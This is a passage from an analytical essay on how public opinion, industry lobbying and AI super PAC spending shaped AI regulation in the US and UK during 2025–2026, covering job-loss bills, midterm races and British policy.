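Public support for testing AI was already high in the University of Maryland's 2025 survey, so it can't explain why these bills appeared when they did. Then, in the autumn of 2026, people inside the industry issued alarming warnings and the Democrats won an election. These events may have made lawmakers pay more attention to an opinion voters had held for some time.

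Members of both parties now tell colleagues that voters want regulation. In the same series as Trahan's article, the Republican Nathaniel Moran argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let America move fast. Both writers cite public opinion to support bills or principles they favour, which is the use of polls that Jacobs and Shapiro described. Neither article is evidence that its writer would have taken a different position if the polls had differed.

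Companies are also trying to write the rules. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could prevent stronger regulation later. A company can support regulation in general, as most voters do, and still lobby for rules that require little of it.

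### Why so little has happened on jobs

Politicians have made many proposals to deal with job losses. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make large companies report layoffs caused by AI to the Labor Department. In 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Greg Casar proposed funding jobs programmes with a tax on the use of AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction until there were safeguards for workers and others. None of these has become law. The most concrete step has been a small one by New York State, which in 2025 added a box to its mass-layoff form for employers to tick if automation was a cause.

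Polls appear to show strong support for such measures. *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*, published by Common Dreams, reports on a poll of about 2,500 working-class voters commissioned by Working Families Power, a progressive advocacy group. In the poll, 73% worried that AI would lead to job losses, 84% supported free training for displaced workers and 69% supported taxing large companies that replace workers with AI. Common Dreams suggests that the results could strengthen progressive politicians' case, but the poll can't have prompted Warren and Casar's tax, which they had announced the month before.

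More people worry about jobs than oppose preempting state laws, yet the opponents of preemption have had more success. One reason is that they only needed Congress to do nothing, while people who want help for displaced workers need it to pass a new law and find the money. The American system gives opponents many chances to stop a bill, so the public can block a policy more easily than it can get a new one. This fits Gilens and Page's finding that even very popular changes fail more often than not.

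Voters also agree less about the remedy than about the problem. Blue Rose Research asked 12,000 Americans what they would want if machines did almost all paid work. More chose a government job guarantee than a universal basic income, but Ramamurti reports that people who had voted for both Biden and Harris leaned towards the basic income. In the working-class poll, support for taxing companies was 15 points lower than support for training, and the training question left out who would pay. Lawmakers can tell themselves that most voters want action but that no particular bill has majority support.

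New claims for unemployment benefits are still low, so job losses from AI are mostly a forecast. A legislator with limited time has more to gain from acting on prices, which voters complain about now.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Political committees may have made politicians more cautious about following public opinion on AI. The main ones were super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that these super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger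 safeguards.

Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future, on the industry's side, spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher. It's hard to see the result as a vote against regulation, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety.

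Defeating Bores may have helped the industry anyway, if it taught other politicians that sponsoring an AI law can bring well-funded opposition. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says one aim of the industry's committees is to punish lawmakers who push state AI rules. In September, Common Dreams' *'F*ck the Consultants'* (2026) quoted a complaint that candidates were avoiding a popular issue for fear of attack ads. This kind of influence is hard to measure, because a candidate who stays silent leaves no vote or statement to study. It would also mean that money was weakening public opinion's effect on politicians without changing the opinion itself.

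After the primaries, the committees also became more cautious. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, published a few days before the vote, that they had spent $50.7 million on primaries, but that only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general-election races. Observers told Sledge that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Another possible explanation is that they wanted goodwill in the next Congress, which a committee can earn by giving money to likely winners. Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats in the general election. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) describes cryptocurrency committees backing likely winners for this reason, which also lets them advertise a high success rate.

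The industry's largest investment in a competitive general-election race was in South Carolina, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network backed in close races also lost, so a bad year for Republicans probably explains more of these results than AI does, though Leading the Future's spending evidently wasn't enough to overcome it.

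Voters had a more direct influence on data centres because they decided the matter themselves through ballot measures. In November they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 measures, according to Stan. They were voting on something near their homes, with effects they could picture, which is seldom true of federal rules for AI models.

### Britain

The British public has favoured AI regulation for several years, but the UK has no dedicated AI law. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published in 2025, 72% of people said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2022–23. And 88% thought it important that the government or regulators could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but its government did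 not introduce them.

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Most people in the surveys wanted a power to stop harmful products, which is one form of human control. But the surveys mostly asked about everyday uses of AI and domestic regulators, while Burnham was warning about systems that might improve themselves without human direction and proposing an international agreement. When Rethink Priorities had earlier asked British adults to name likely causes of human extinction, few mentioned AI.

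The timing also points to causes other than polls. Support for regulation was already high in 2022–23. Burnham spoke later, a few months after the industry's warnings and shortly before Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. A prime minister who wants international agreement may be trying to create public concern about losing control of AI as much as responding to it. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so people who want new powers for British regulators will have to wait.
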